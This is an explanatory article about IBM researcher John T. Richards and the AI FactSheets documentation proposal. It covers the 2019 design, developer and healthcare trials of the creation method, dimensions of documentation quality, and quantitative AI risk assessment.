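# John T. Richards and IBM's AI FactSheets

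## Richards and the 2019 FactSheets proposal

John T. Richards is a cognitive psychologist and a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. He joined IBM's research division in 1978. For most of his career he worked on voice mail, web access for disabled people and programmers' productivity. In the late 2010s he began studying what would give people good reason to trust an AI system, and he worked with colleagues at IBM on AI FactSheets. A FactSheet is a structured record of an AI model or service's purpose, data, performance, risks and deployment, and of the tests its makers ran.

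A bank that buys a credit-scoring service sends an applicant's details to the supplier's computers and gets a score back. The bank cannot see which data the supplier trained the system on, or whether anyone checked it on applicants like the bank's own. The supplier knows these things or could find out, so the idea is for it to report them in a standard written form, called a FactSheet.

### From voice mail to AI

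Richards took a bachelor's degree in psychology at Alma College in Michigan in 1974 and a doctorate in cognitive psychology at the University of Oregon in 1978. He went straight to IBM, into a team that, according to SIGCHI, built the world's first voice mail system. (SIGCHI is the Association for Computing Machinery's group for human-computer interaction. It gave Richards its Lifetime Practice Award in 2021.)

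One of Richards's early projects, the Olympic Message System, carried voice messages to and between athletes at the 1984 Games in Los Angeles. *The 1984 Olympic Message System* (Gould, Boies and colleagues, 1987), on which Richards was fourth of five authors, describes how the project tested three design principles: study the users and their tasks early, measure how well people can use drafts and prototypes, and redesign as often as the measurements require. When 450 system designers and developers wrote down the steps they would recommend for designing an office system, 26 percent named none of these principles and another 35 percent named only one, even though the principles sound obvious.

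In December 1983 the team printed scenarios of what a caller would hear and press, and it drafted the user guides before programming began. It then tested the guides on people and revised the English one for athletes more than 200 times. These short guides became the definitive documents for the whole system. When test users got stuck, the experimenters asked them what they wished they knew at that moment and used the answers to write the help messages. The finished system worked in 12 languages, and 40 percent of the Olympians used it at least once. The developers judged that the Olympians liked it, based on working in the athletes' villages every day.

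Richards later led IBM's User Interface Institute. He and a team built accessibilityWorks, a browser extension for people with visual, motor and cognitive disabilities. With funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, he also worked on ways to measure the productivity of people who program parallel and scientific computers. According to an online bibliography, *John T. Richards*, he turned to AI in 2018 with papers on AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit for detecting and reducing bias in models. Papers on a sister toolkit, AI Explainability 360, followed. SIGCHI says his work included designing web demonstrations of how such toolkits work.

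*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) and *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people rate chatbots' apologies, both list Richards's affiliation as IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York. These papers date from June and July 2025 and are the newest in the bibliography, so it is slightly uncertain whether he is still there at the end of 2026.

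The August 2018 preprint of the FactSheets proposal and its February 2019 revision do not list Richards as an author. The version published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in summer 2019 lists 14 authors, including Richards. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) names them in alphabetical order, so his twelfth place does not show how much he contributed. The arguments below are those of the group as a whole.

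### A declaration in place of a certificate

Arnold and colleagues start from the AI service, a function that customers call over a network without seeing how it works. Their simple example transcribes recorded speech. For such services, they borrow the supplier's declaration of conformity (SDoC) from telecommunications, transport and other industries. An SDoC is a supplier's written assurance, with evidence, that a product meets stated requirements. The supplier normally runs the tests itself, and often the law doesn't require it to issue an SDoC.

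The paper contrasts this with certification, which it describes as mandatory and dependent on third-party tests. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts the manufacturer's own declaration for many goods, but requires children's products to be tested by a laboratory it has accepted.

The paper's survey of other industries includes cases that don't fit that contrast, because who does the testing is separate from whether the law requires it. The Commission requires declarations from manufacturers, so some self-declarations are compulsory. Outside certification can be voluntary, as it is for the data repositories that pay CoreTrustSeal a small fee for its seal. In the stock market, a company must write its own prospectus, and the Securities and Exchange Commission examines it, comments and expects corrections. A government that wanted something like FactSheets would therefore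 have options besides leaving suppliers alone or sending every product to a laboratory, which matters for the paper's argument about regulation.

### What the supplier has to answer

Arnold and colleagues propose a long list of questions in five groups.

| Group | What it covers | Sample questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The supplier, the service and its uses | What should customers use the output for? Does a person look at it before anyone acts on it? |
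| Basic performance | Tests by the supplier and by others | Which datasets did you test on, and why did you choose those metrics? How could an outsider verify the results? |
| Safety | Unintended harm, including bias, unexplained outputs and changing data | Did you check each dataset for bias? Can people whom the service harms obtain redress? |
| Security | Deliberate harm | How could someone attack or abuse the service? For which applications is it unsuitable? |
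| Lineage | Records that an auditor would need | Which data did you train on? When did you last update the models, and how far did performance change? |

The group defines safety broadly, to include ordinary error and what it calls epistemic uncertainty, the developer's ignorance of how far the training data differ from the conditions in which the service will be used. A model trained on last year's loan applications, for example, may do badly on this year's because the applicants have changed. Safety also includes fairness, since biased training data differ from the fairer data one would have wanted. Under the proposal, developers would break down performance results by the groups that matter to the customer, such as ages or regions, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of them.

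A few of the questions are legally sensitive, including one that asks what trade-offs the supplier made between people's rights and its business interests. The supplier may answer "Proprietary." The paper gives this permission in its introduction to the purpose questions, but elsewhere it accepts more generally that suppliers may withhold details for competitive reasons. It also suggests a minimum level of disclosure. For example, a company that sells fraud detection for health insurance claims may keep its algorithm secret, but it should still name the general type of algorithm and supply sample outputs with explanations of how the system reached them.

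The rule for test results is stricter. The supplier may add results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and each change to the service requires a new version, so customers have a series of permanent records. This stops a supplier from quietly deleting a bad result after publication, but not from running a test in private and never entering the result. The closest the group comes to a solution is automation. It expects the software that builds the service to fill in most of the FactSheet along the way, in a secure form that others can audit. If that worked, a supplier would have to tamper with the record deliberately to leave out a bad result.

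The proposal was still only a design. The preprint's only completed examples were for two fictitious services, one that verified fingerprints and one that found trending topics on social media. The authors report no trial in which a real supplier filled in the form or a real customer used one to choose between services. That gap is noticeable in a paper co-written by Richards, one of the designers of the Olympic Message System, though the group's later work partly filled it. The authors do describe the list as a way to start a conversation, and they doubt that any single list could suit every industry.

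### Why a supplier would volunteer

The economic argument is about unequal information, and Arnold and colleagues cite George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" (bad used cars). Suppose half of all transcription services are worth $100 a month to a hospital and half are worth $40, but the hospital cannot tell them apart. It will pay no more than the average, $70. If a good service costs $80 a month to run, its supplier leaves the market, and the hospital can buy only the bad ones. Both sides lose, because the hospital would have paid more than $80 for a service it knew was good. A standard document that let the hospital recognise the good service would solve this problem, and the honest supplier would have a commercial reason to publish one.

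The paper derives a sequence from this. FactSheets are voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers still have to agree on the questions and because compulsion might burden an industry that is still developing. Customers come to prefer services that have a FactSheet, and competitors then feel pressure to follow until it is a requirement in practice, as the paper says happened with Energy Star labels on appliances. The paper's citation for this peer pressure is a field experiment on openness in local governments, a setting quite different from companies competing for customers. Third-party certification may come last, "probably only" for the applications with the highest stakes, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for the public sector. Read literally, this covers a lot, since enterprise applications alone would include a large part of what a company like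 IBM sells.

The paper records an objection to this in one sentence, citing a 2018 article by Paul Nemitz on constitutional democracy and AI. The objection is that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation. The paper does not answer this directly and moves on to certification.

Other parts of the paper suggest an indirect reply. Richards and his co-authors warn that compulsory outside validation could stifle a young industry if it comes while the requirements are still immature. This concern had some merit in 2019. The group knew of no standard way to test how a model copes with changing data, for example, so lawmakers who wanted a certified result would have had no test to specify. But the warning does not apply to a law that only requires suppliers to answer the questions and has regulators read the answers, as happens with a company's prospectus.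 The paper describes that arrangement in its survey but omits it from its forecast.

The market mechanism works only if customers can tell an accurate FactSheet from a flattering one. Arnold and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They do not want suppliers to choose their own metrics and test conditions, since a supplier could choose whichever make the service look good. They propose defining each metric precisely enough for customers to repeat the test, which would make compulsory third-party testing unnecessary. But they also justify FactSheets by saying that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services, and those businesses are not going to rerun a benchmark. Either somebody else has to check the figures or suppliers have to be penalized for false ones. The paper offers part of an answer in a passage on misuse, which says that a FactSheet can form the basis of a service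 level agreement, the contract that fixes what the supplier must deliver. A supplier that put false figures into that contract would risk having to pay compensation.

Contracts protect customers, however, and the credit-scoring company's customer is the bank, not the person turned down for a loan. The proposed questions cover consent and redress for such people, but the pressure to answer well comes from the bank, which may care much more about default rates. Nemitz's objection seems right here, and the paper's market argument does not answer it. Starting with voluntary FactSheets was a sensible way to find out which questions were worth asking, but it is a poor reason to delay legislation where the people at risk are not the buyers.

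Later voluntary commitments provide only indirect evidence about how FactSheets would work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies, including IBM, on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. IBM earned credit for reporting inappropriate uses, a topic close to one of the FactSheet questions, because its service descriptions set out restrictions. It earned none for empowering its trust and safety team, because the scorers found no relevant evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 AI companies' published plans for managing serious risks. The median score for risk governance was 20 percent, the highest was 49 percent, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal auditing. These plans serve a different purpose from FactSheets, and a company may have auditors it doesn't mention.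 Still, the companies knew outsiders would read the plans, so the low scores give little support to the hope that publicity alone will make suppliers thorough.

### Datasheets, model cards and the whole service

FactSheets was one of several AI documentation proposals made within a couple of years. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed datasheets, which describe how a dataset was created and what uses it suits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards shortly after the first FactSheets preprint. A model card is a short document about a single trained model.

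| | Datasheet | Model card | FactSheet (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit documented | One dataset | One trained model | A whole service, perhaps with several models and datasets inside |
| Author | The dataset's creators | The model's developers | The service's supplier |
| Main reader | Someone deciding whether to use the data | Someone judging whether the model suits a use | A developer or business that wants to build on the service |
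| Content | A common list of questions, which authors adapt | Common headings, which authors adapt | A common core, with more for high stakes and particular industries |

The three differ least in the last row. In 2019 all of them were suggested lists with room for adjustment, and the IBM group made it a central point only later that no single template fits every reader. They are also compatible, since the FactSheet questions include a request for a datasheet for each dataset that has one. The readers differ more. The team that builds an AI service consists mostly of data scientists, while the people who use it tend to be software developers, and Arnold and colleagues argue that this gap in expertise makes a standard form more necessary, as with food labels.

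*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) criticizes model cards and datasheets as static records that do not fully capture what happens downstream, such as the decisions people make with a model and when they override it. The versioned FactSheet is less static, but it too records mainly what the supplier knows, and the supplier seldom sees the customer's decisions.

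The main difference between a FactSheet and a model card is that a FactSheet documents a whole service, which may contain several models. The paper's second example is a speech translation service, which takes in a recording in one language and returns speech in another. It uses at least three models: one turns speech into text, one translates the text, and one reads the translation aloud. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the first model transcribes it as "fifty". In the results on that model's card, this is one wrong word among thousands. The second model then translates "fifty milligrams" correctly, and the third pronounces it clearly. Neither of them has made an error by its own measures, but the patient hears the wrong dose, spoken fluently.

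Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. If each model gets 95 percent of sentences right, a reader with both cards might expect the service to be about 95 percent accurate. If the errors are independent and neither model corrects the other's, the service's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95, or roughly 90 percent. It could well be lower, because the developers may have measured the translation model on clean written text, and transcribed speech has missing punctuation, false starts and misheard names. The speech recogniser may also do worse with some accents, and the translation model's card cannot show this because that model receives only text. Only a test of the whole service on recordings of different speakers will show who gets bad translations.

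Arnold and colleagues argue for documenting services partly because safe components can make an unsafe system, and it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. The translation service, for instance, could catch the wrong dose by reading numbers back to the doctor for confirmation, without any improvement to the recogniser. Someone who finds a fault in the whole service still needs the documents for its parts to trace it, and the paper suggests that a supplier who buys in a model should get a FactSheet for it and include that in its own. But a FactSheet for the service helps only if the supplier has tested the service from end to end. Combining the three model cards into one FactSheet would not show whether the service gets the dose right.

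Like FactSheets, the system cards that AI laboratories publish with new models in 2026 are written by the developer and mostly report its own tests, though some include results from outside testers. But system cards tend to be long reports whose contents each laboratory chooses, so a reader cannot easily compare two companies' answers to the same question. They also describe a general-purpose model and its safeguards before most customers have built anything on it, whereas the 2019 FactSheet begins with a particular service and its intended use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes documentation, which records details such as training data and intended uses, from transparency reports, which disclose a company's risk management to the public, industry groups or governments. System cards are closer to transparency reports. Under the 2019 proposal, one document would serve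 both purposes, with builders filling it in as they worked and customers reading the same record afterwards.

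## How a FactSheet is made and what trials found

The 2019 proposal assumed that developers could answer its questions. Seven IBM researchers, including Richards, tested this the same year. *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (Hind, Houde et al., 2019) reports that developers mostly liked the idea of a FactSheet but struggled to write a good one. Some had forgotten what they did to their data, and many could not picture who would read the answers.

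### Developers try the questions

The group first interviewed six data scientists, three of them from outside its organisation, about where a FactSheet might help. One had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to know how its makers had built it. Another had to present results to a manager with no background in statistics.

Nine IBM developers then received a sample FactSheet with 39 questions, drawn from the 2019 list, and wrote one for a model or service of their own, imagining readers who were browsing a marketplace of models. Six of them returned for a second session and answered only ten questions. A researcher went through the answers with them and asked for their reasons. The developers welcomed the shorter form but still found the task difficult and slow, so the length of the list was not the main problem.

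Forgetting was a large part of the difficulty. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to recover how a data scientist had transformed the training data. This was an easy case, because the data scientist was still available to ask and the dataset had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns, which had been cut to 12. The history eventually turned up in an old notebook, a file that mixes code with notes.

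Most developers assumed that bias would not arise with their model and wrote that the question was not applicable, though the researchers' follow-up questions showed that in some cases it could. Hind and colleagues suspect that even developers who know the standard measures of bias might stop after noting that the data contain no protected variable, such as race, and not look for a variable that can stand in for one, such as postcode. This is a problem for the original proposal, which focused mainly on suppliers who hide bad results. A developer who writes "not applicable" in good faith can complete the whole form without hiding anything and still tell the reader nothing about bias.

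The developers also found it hard to know what readers would need, and those who knew their model best tended to leave out things a newcomer would need to know. The researchers found two exceptions, in human resources and finance, where the writers knew exactly who would review the document. Finance teams wrote about 100 pages for regulators whose criteria they knew in advance.

Based on this, Hind and colleagues recommended that software record facts as they arise, before people forget them. They also recommended that difficult questions come with hints and examples of good answers, and that a question developers often dismiss could be split into a series of smaller ones. They also proposed FactSheet templates, sets of questions that would select and arrange the facts for a particular kind of reader, though someone would still have to work out what each kind of reader needed.

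### The seven steps

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues based the procedure in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) on their experience making nearly two dozen FactSheets for models for tasks ranging from translation to crop forecasting. Richards is the first author of this paper and of its revision, *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2021).

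A small FactSheets team inside the organisation runs the process. The authors explain it using two invented employees. Priya is a data scientist who has built a model, which makes her a fact producer. Carmen, a fact consumer, is a model validator who independently tests models before the organisation uses them. The papers don't specify what Priya's model does, so the example here is a model that scores loan applications.

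1. Know the consumers. The team asks Carmen what she does now when she checks a model and which decisions the FactSheet should help her make. It also asks how much she knows about the algorithms and about lending, since that determines which terms need explaining. The team comes away with a list of her information needs.
2. Know the producers. Priya talks through a particular model she built, preferably a recent, important or difficult one. The team asks what she did that nobody else knows about, and whether she has ever spoken to Carmen. The result is a list of facts that Priya could supply, divided into those that software could record and those that she would have to write herself.
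3. Create a template. The team turns the two lists into questions under headings. One heading might be "Potential Sources of Error", which would bring together unrepresentative training data and the model's sensitivity to drift, meaning changes in the incoming data over time. For each question the team decides who or what will answer it, and whether Priya should see an example of a good answer.
4. Fill in the template. The team writes a trial FactSheet itself and checks whether Carmen could understand each answer and act on it. This produces a rough FactSheet and usually some corrections to the template.
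5. Have the actual producers create a FactSheet. Priya answers the questions about data and training, the business owner explains the model's purpose, and the engineer who will run the model covers deployment. Carmen becomes a producer as well, because she records her own tests. The authors expect some sections to grow at this stage and others to disappear.
6. Evaluate the FactSheet with its consumers. Carmen goes through it item by item while imagining that she is doing her actual job with it. She points out what is missing, superfluous or confusing, and ranks the items by importance, including the missing ones. She then comments separately on the presentation. If other roles will use the same FactSheet, the team repeats the exercise with each of them.
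7. Devise other templates. The team starts again for readers it has not yet served, such as regulators, an external review board or sales staff.

The steps are numbered, but the authors expect teams to return to earlier ones often. To start, a team only needs to find one person in each role and talk to each for half an hour. The approach is similar to the one used for the Olympic Message System.

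The 2021 revision extends the method with a recommendation to involve the people a model affects, such as loan applicants or patients, and particularly people who have experienced marginalisation. They may spot harms that the developers miss. But the roles the paper lists for evaluating the finished FactSheet are all inside the organisation.

### One template or many

Richards and his co-authors hold that for FactSheets "one size does not fit all". Carmen needs details of how Priya selected and cleaned the data. The business owner wants to know whether the model works as intended, and a regulator wants evidence that it complies with the rules. A FactSheet in a regulated industry may run to 100 pages or more, while one for a start-up's simple component may need to cover little beyond the component's purpose, inputs and outputs.

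The 2020 paper's best evidence for this is a model that needs two quite different templates. The model, Object Detector, finds and labels 80 kinds of object in photographs, and IBM offered it in an open catalogue for developers. The catalogue's template has ten questions, and the completed FactSheet is frank in places. When the testers added even the mildest random noise or blur to the images, the stability of the model's output fell to about half. They had time to run only a single step of a deliberate attack on the model, and warned that a longer attack would probably do more damage. On bias, the FactSheet cites an outside study of gender in the training data and says that nobody had fully evaluated other kinds. It also says that nobody evaluated domain shift (how the model performs on data unlike its training data).

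A developer can decide from this whether to try the model. In the authors' example, the developer then builds it into a service for a town. Residents send in photos of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants, and the service dispatches a repair crew. The town's ethics review board, which has to approve the service, has little need for details of the model's architecture. It wants to know how the service handles photos that could be traced to somebody's phone, and whether the model does worse on crowded streets, since richer and emptier neighbourhoods might then get more repairs. The sample template for the board calls for all possible issues of bias "even if there are no protected attributes in the training data". This wording rules out the easy answer that Hind and colleagues had worried about.

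Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), they similarly conclude that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. A dense technical report of more than 50 pages may suit an AI researcher but be inaccessible to everyone else.

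The case against a universal template is strong for documents that circulate within one organisation but weaker for those meant for buyers. Many participants in the 2019 study wanted to compare FactSheets, and the original market argument depended on such comparisons. If every supplier designs a template around its own readers, a hospital choosing between two transcription services may find that their FactSheets cover different questions. Public agencies have dealt with this by standardising the questions. Every vendor answers the same set in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, a form "heavily inspired" by IBM's project.

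Richards and colleagues expected standards to emerge eventually and, like nutrition labels, to be useful for some purposes. Working groups now draft documentation templates after community workshops and then pass the drafts to the International Organization for Standardization, according to *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026). A short common form with tailored additions would keep most of the benefits of both approaches, and the IBM group moved towards that idea after watching other people use its method.

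### The healthcare trial

The people who devised the method were experts in user research, so their own FactSheets could not show whether ordinary developers could use it. In *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022, revised 2024), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind followed an AI organisation in healthcare that tried the method for three months. None of its developers had training in user research techniques. They worked from AI FactSheets 360, a public website that, according to IBM's *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, offers the method along with example FactSheets and research papers.

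The organisation documented four models. Model A was a set of models that helped investigators find the relevant insurance policy when looking into fraud and waste in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Model B, in its 21st version, predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. Model C, still in development, predicted surgical complications, and model D identified groups whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did. The developers finished FactSheets for A and B and had at least a first draft for C and D.

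The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Seven were with the six people who made the FactSheets, one of whom worked on two models. The other ten were with consumers of the two finished FactSheets.

The most informative episode began when a data scientist on model A, to save time, skipped the conversations with consumers and started from an example on the website, planning to get feedback afterwards. Much of the content was wrong for its readers, and the team "rewrote quite a lot of it". After that the teams talked to consumers first, and three of the six makers later called this the most important step. The episode is only one case, but it is the closest thing in the study to a comparison of the method with a borrowed template.

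The makers also changed the procedure by showing each consumer the relevant part as soon as it was ready, without waiting for a complete FactSheet. One of them drew up a six-week schedule for later teams, because the website had no guidance on how long the work should take.

In all seven interviews, the makers agreed the process would make documentation more consistent, mainly by gathering scattered documents in one place. In five, they said it had revealed new things to document, such as the model's maturity and technical requirements. They said it made useful documentation easier to create in only four interviews, and that it improved their documentation practices in three. It helped them find new consumers in two, both for model A, so for the later models the benefit of that step came from listening to readers the makers already knew about.

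Each maker spent between 6 and 24 hours on a model, including meetings. In early results from three IBM teams, Richards and colleagues had found that roughly half of the time went on gathering feedback from consumers and revising the content. In the healthcare trial, the makers' most common complaint was that these conversations were hard to schedule. This much work is easy to justify for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, but would be harder to justify for an organisation with hundreds of minor models, unless later FactSheets took much less time than the first.

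Piorkowski and colleagues write that others in an organisation can reuse a tailored template with very little additional work, but their figures only partly support this. The two makers of model A spent 39 hours in total on its FactSheet. The three on model B, who started from A's template, spent 33. One person spent 24 hours on model C and had only a draft at the end of the study. Only model D, at 6 to 8 hours for a draft, took little time. The models differed in maturity and in how much documentation already existed, so the totals are a rough guide at best, but they do not show a steep fall in the time needed.

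Nine of the ten consumers preferred the FactSheet to the documentation they had before, and the exception was someone who already knew model B's existing documents well. Consumers also rated the FactSheets highly for qualities such as completeness and clarity, though seven of the ten could name something that was missing.

| Consumer | What the FactSheet lacked |
|---|---|
| Product manager (A) | Existing deployments and customers, prices, more on how the model differs from competitors |
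| Regulatory specialist (A) | Known risks and the measures taken against them, costs and benefits of deployment, help with reading the metrics |
| Customer-facing employee (A) | What the metrics mean for the business, and which values are good or bad |
| Business analyst (A) | Which values of the metrics are good or bad |
| Researcher (A) | Data sources, cleaning and limitations, training details, definitions of bias and explainability |
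| Data scientist (A) | Customer feedback, past evaluations, possible improvements |
| Customer-facing employee (B) | An evaluation for the particular customer |
| Domain expert (A), consultant (B), database administrator (B) | Nothing |

Piorkowski and colleagues take this as further evidence that no single template is enough, since the gaps mostly differ by role. That is true of the product manager's prices, but several of the other missing items are standard. The 39 questions of 2019 already covered safety risks, training datasets and how the developers had transformed the data. A team that designs its template from interviews can leave out something a fixed list would have required, and here the regulatory specialist was not told the known risks. The finding therefore supports a compulsory set of core questions at least as well as tailoring.

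The authors expect what they call "base plus extensions" to become the dominant pattern. The fields for purpose, training data, inputs and outputs had carried over from their earlier FactSheets to healthcare, where the teams added fields for their own domain. The first version of the study, *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022), went further and described a possible top level that would be nearly universal, with specialised tiers below it. The 2024 revision unfortunately drops that passage, which is the group's clearest answer to the problem of comparing FactSheets.

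The trial provides limited evidence because the researchers were evaluating their own method and the participants worked for the same company. The first version called the healthcare team "independent"; the revision drops the word and states that everyone had the same employer. The interviews relied on people's memories of what they had done. The trial covered only ten consumers and two finished FactSheets in one organisation, so its figures are a poor guide to how common such results would be elsewhere.

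The lack of a comparison group matters more, because the study cannot separate the effect of the seven steps from the effect of tidying the documentation. Before the trial, the documentation was scattered over several places and sometimes contradicted itself. Consumers most praised having one reliable document with links to the rest, and they might have been nearly as pleased if someone had spent the same hours tidying the old files into a fixed form. The study also did not test whether the method works in less favourable conditions. The empirical papers that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed often describe practitioners who lack the time or incentive to write documentation at all, whereas the healthcare organisation was running a pilot and its staff evidently had time.

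None of the ratings measured whether the statements in a FactSheet were correct. Piorkowski and colleagues report no check on whether developers now gave better answers about bias, and they did not measure decisions. A direct test would give validators like Carmen several models with known faults, some with FactSheets and some with the old documents, and count how many faults they caught. The researchers deliberately limited the trial to people who build and use documentation inside the company, reasonably arguing that good public documents are hard to write without good internal ones. The trial therefore included no hospital patients or outside regulators, and it provides no evidence that FactSheets reduced harm to anyone.

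## Measuring documentation quality and AI risk

Two years before the healthcare trial, the group had tried to work out what ratings of a FactSheet's quality should cover. Piorkowski, González, Richards and a fourth author had been helping IBM teams write FactSheets and found it hard to tell whether the results were any good. In their 2020 paper, *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, they proposed nine dimensions of quality and tried them with working data scientists.

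### Nine dimensions of quality

A reader scores one fact at a time, meaning one section of a FactSheet such as the model's purpose or its training data.

| Dimension | A good fact... | Maxim the group matched it to |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | leaves out nothing the reader needs to understand it | Quality |
| Supporting evidence | backs up any claim that needs backing | Quality |
| Vocabulary choice | uses words that suit its readers | Quality |
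| Clarity | contains nothing ambiguous or obscure | Quality |
| Conciseness | contains nothing superfluous | Quantity |
| Relevance | answers the question in its heading | Relation |
| Structure | has a logical order | Relation |
| Representation | uses a suitable form, such as text, a graph or a table | Manner |
| Navigability | makes it easy to find a particular item | Manner |

The group drew the dimensions partly from research on software documentation, favouring qualities that appeared in more than one study. It used the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation to check that the list had no large gaps. The maxims are to be truthful and have evidence (quality), to give as much information as the exchange requires (quantity), to be relevant (relation) and to be clear (manner).

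Some of the dimensions are oddly matched to Grice's maxims. Clarity, for example, is listed under quality, the maxim about truthfulness, although the maxim of manner covers clarity. This doesn't affect the ratings, but it obscures a gap, because none of the four dimensions under quality covers whether the fact is true. The group had found that accuracy was one of the recurring qualities in the software research, but it did not make the list.

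Thirty-five data scientists at a large technology company then tried the dimensions on six published FactSheets. They made 125 ratings covering 30 facts. Each rating was one of four grades, from "very poor" (−2) to "very good" (2).

One of the FactSheets described a breast cancer detector, and its "poor conditions" fact was supposed to explain when the detector performs badly. It scored 1.3 for relevance but −0.7 for completeness and −1.0 for supporting evidence. An author could use these scores to improve the section, which is on the right subject but needs more detail and some test results. However, only three people rated it, and they disagreed strongly. Two ratings of "very poor" and one of "very good" would produce the completeness score.

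The pattern across FactSheets is more convincing. Piorkowski and colleagues reported average scores for five of the six, leaving out one with few ratings. The "poor conditions" fact scored no higher than 0.3 for completeness in any of the five, and it scored below zero for supporting evidence in three. The facts about training data scored much higher, and all six raters agreed that the object detector's was good. Perhaps developers find it easier to describe data they have already used than failures they would have to go looking for. But a hospital choosing a cancer detector probably needs to know about the failures most.

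Most participants found each dimension useful, with completeness (28 votes) and supporting evidence (27) the most popular. Sixteen thought navigability was not useful, probably because it matters more for a whole FactSheet than for one short section.

### Helping developers to write

The group also tested whether a little help would lead to better facts. Nineteen developers who had each recently finished a model had 20 minutes to write one section about it. Seven had no help, six first spent 10 minutes looking at example FactSheets, and six first spent 10 minutes on four questions from the FactSheets method. The questions were what information mattered most, what the reader would want to know, which terms needed defining, and what the writer knew that others might not. Everyone wrote for Carmen, who in this study had six months' experience in data science and none with neural networks.

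Three people who had written FactSheets, including one of the paper's authors, scored the results. They found no significant difference between the groups on any dimension, and some signs that the questions had lowered quality. None of the three conditions reliably produced good facts. One developer described a model's purpose in a single sentence about nodes and their neighbours, which an evaluator thought Carmen would not understand. Another began with the purpose but drifted into training details.

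Each group had six or seven people, who wrote different sections about unrelated models, so the study was likely to detect only a very large effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that the help was useless or that the questions did harm. It also gives little support to the paper's concluding remark that examples seem "somewhat beneficial".

The study provides even less evidence about the full seven-step method, because the developers in it never spoke to a real reader. Like the healthcare trial, it does cast doubt on a tempting shortcut, in which an organisation skips talking to readers and asks developers to imagine them.

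### A readable fact can be false

Fourteen of the 35 raters suggested dimensions they thought were missing. One was "correctness", which the group considered close to supporting evidence. Another was "faithfulness", meaning whether readers can trust the information, for which the group found no match on its list. The group said trustworthy documentation would come partly from AI governance, with enforced rules for how an organisation builds and monitors its models.

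That answer is reasonable, but it implies that readability ratings cannot establish truth. Suppose a FactSheet reports that a detector misses 4 percent of tumours in scans from older machines, and gives the number of scans and a neat table. It could get full marks on all nine dimensions even if the true figure were 14 percent, because the raters see only the text. Somebody has to test the model to check the figure.

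### Inspecting a finished model

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) considers how to test a model whose history is unknown. An organisation may have bought the model from a vendor that supplied no records, or acquired it along with another company. The paper compares the task to a home inspection, since an inspector can find many faults in a house without having seen it built. The assessor must at least be able to send inputs to the model and examine the outputs. Access to the training data allows more thorough tests. A law journal at Seton Hall University published a later version of the paper in 2025.

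They propose five dimensions of risk:

| Dimension | What could go wrong with a credit model |
|---|---|
| Performance and uncertainty | It makes poor predictions for applicants unlike those in its training data |
| Fairness | It treats one group worse for reasons irrelevant to repayment |
| Privacy | An attacker uses it to infer personal details of people in the training data |
| Adversarial robustness | An applicant alters the inputs slightly to get a loan |
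| Explainability | Staff cannot see why it refused someone, so they cannot spot a bad decision |

The authors chose dimensions that already had metrics and that an assessor could test with only the model and its data. This makes the assessment practical, but it means the list depends as much on how easily a risk can be measured as on how serious it is. Explainability only partly meets these criteria because, as the authors acknowledge, the field still needs ways to measure it.

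They set five requirements for a metric. It should give the same result whoever runs it (reliable) and measure what it is supposed to measure (valid). A difference between two scores should reflect a meaningful difference in risk (significant), and the metric should work on different types of model (applicable). The score should also improve when the model does (monotonic).

Validity is especially hard to establish for fairness, which has more than 70 metrics. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. 60 people in one group and 48 in the other would repay a loan, and the model approves exactly those people. The ratio of approval rates is 48/60, or 0.8, which looks like bias. A comparison of error rates shows none, because the model made no mistakes in either group. Both calculations are correct, so choosing between them means deciding whether fairness requires equal approval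 rates or equal accuracy. A history of discrimination that left one group poorer might reasonably affect that decision.

Even with an agreed metric, somebody has to decide what score is good enough. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that a normal blood sugar level has a fixed limit, whereas a safe driving speed depends on the road. Most AI thresholds also depend on context. For example, a company may accept a mediocre fraud detector if fraud costs it little. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit but sets no pass mark.

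### The trouble with a single score

Managers and regulators tend to want one overall number, and the authors expect such scores to be popular. They want a summary score to be understandable, to show how each metric contributed, and to take account of the context in which people will use the model. That last requirement conflicts with comparing models, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assessor scores two credit models from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

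| | Fairness | Robustness | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Model B ranks higher with equal weights, but model A ranks higher once the weight on fairness passes 0.6. A bank that runs the model behind a firewall may worry less about attacks and give fairness a weight of 0.8, which is as valid as equal weights.

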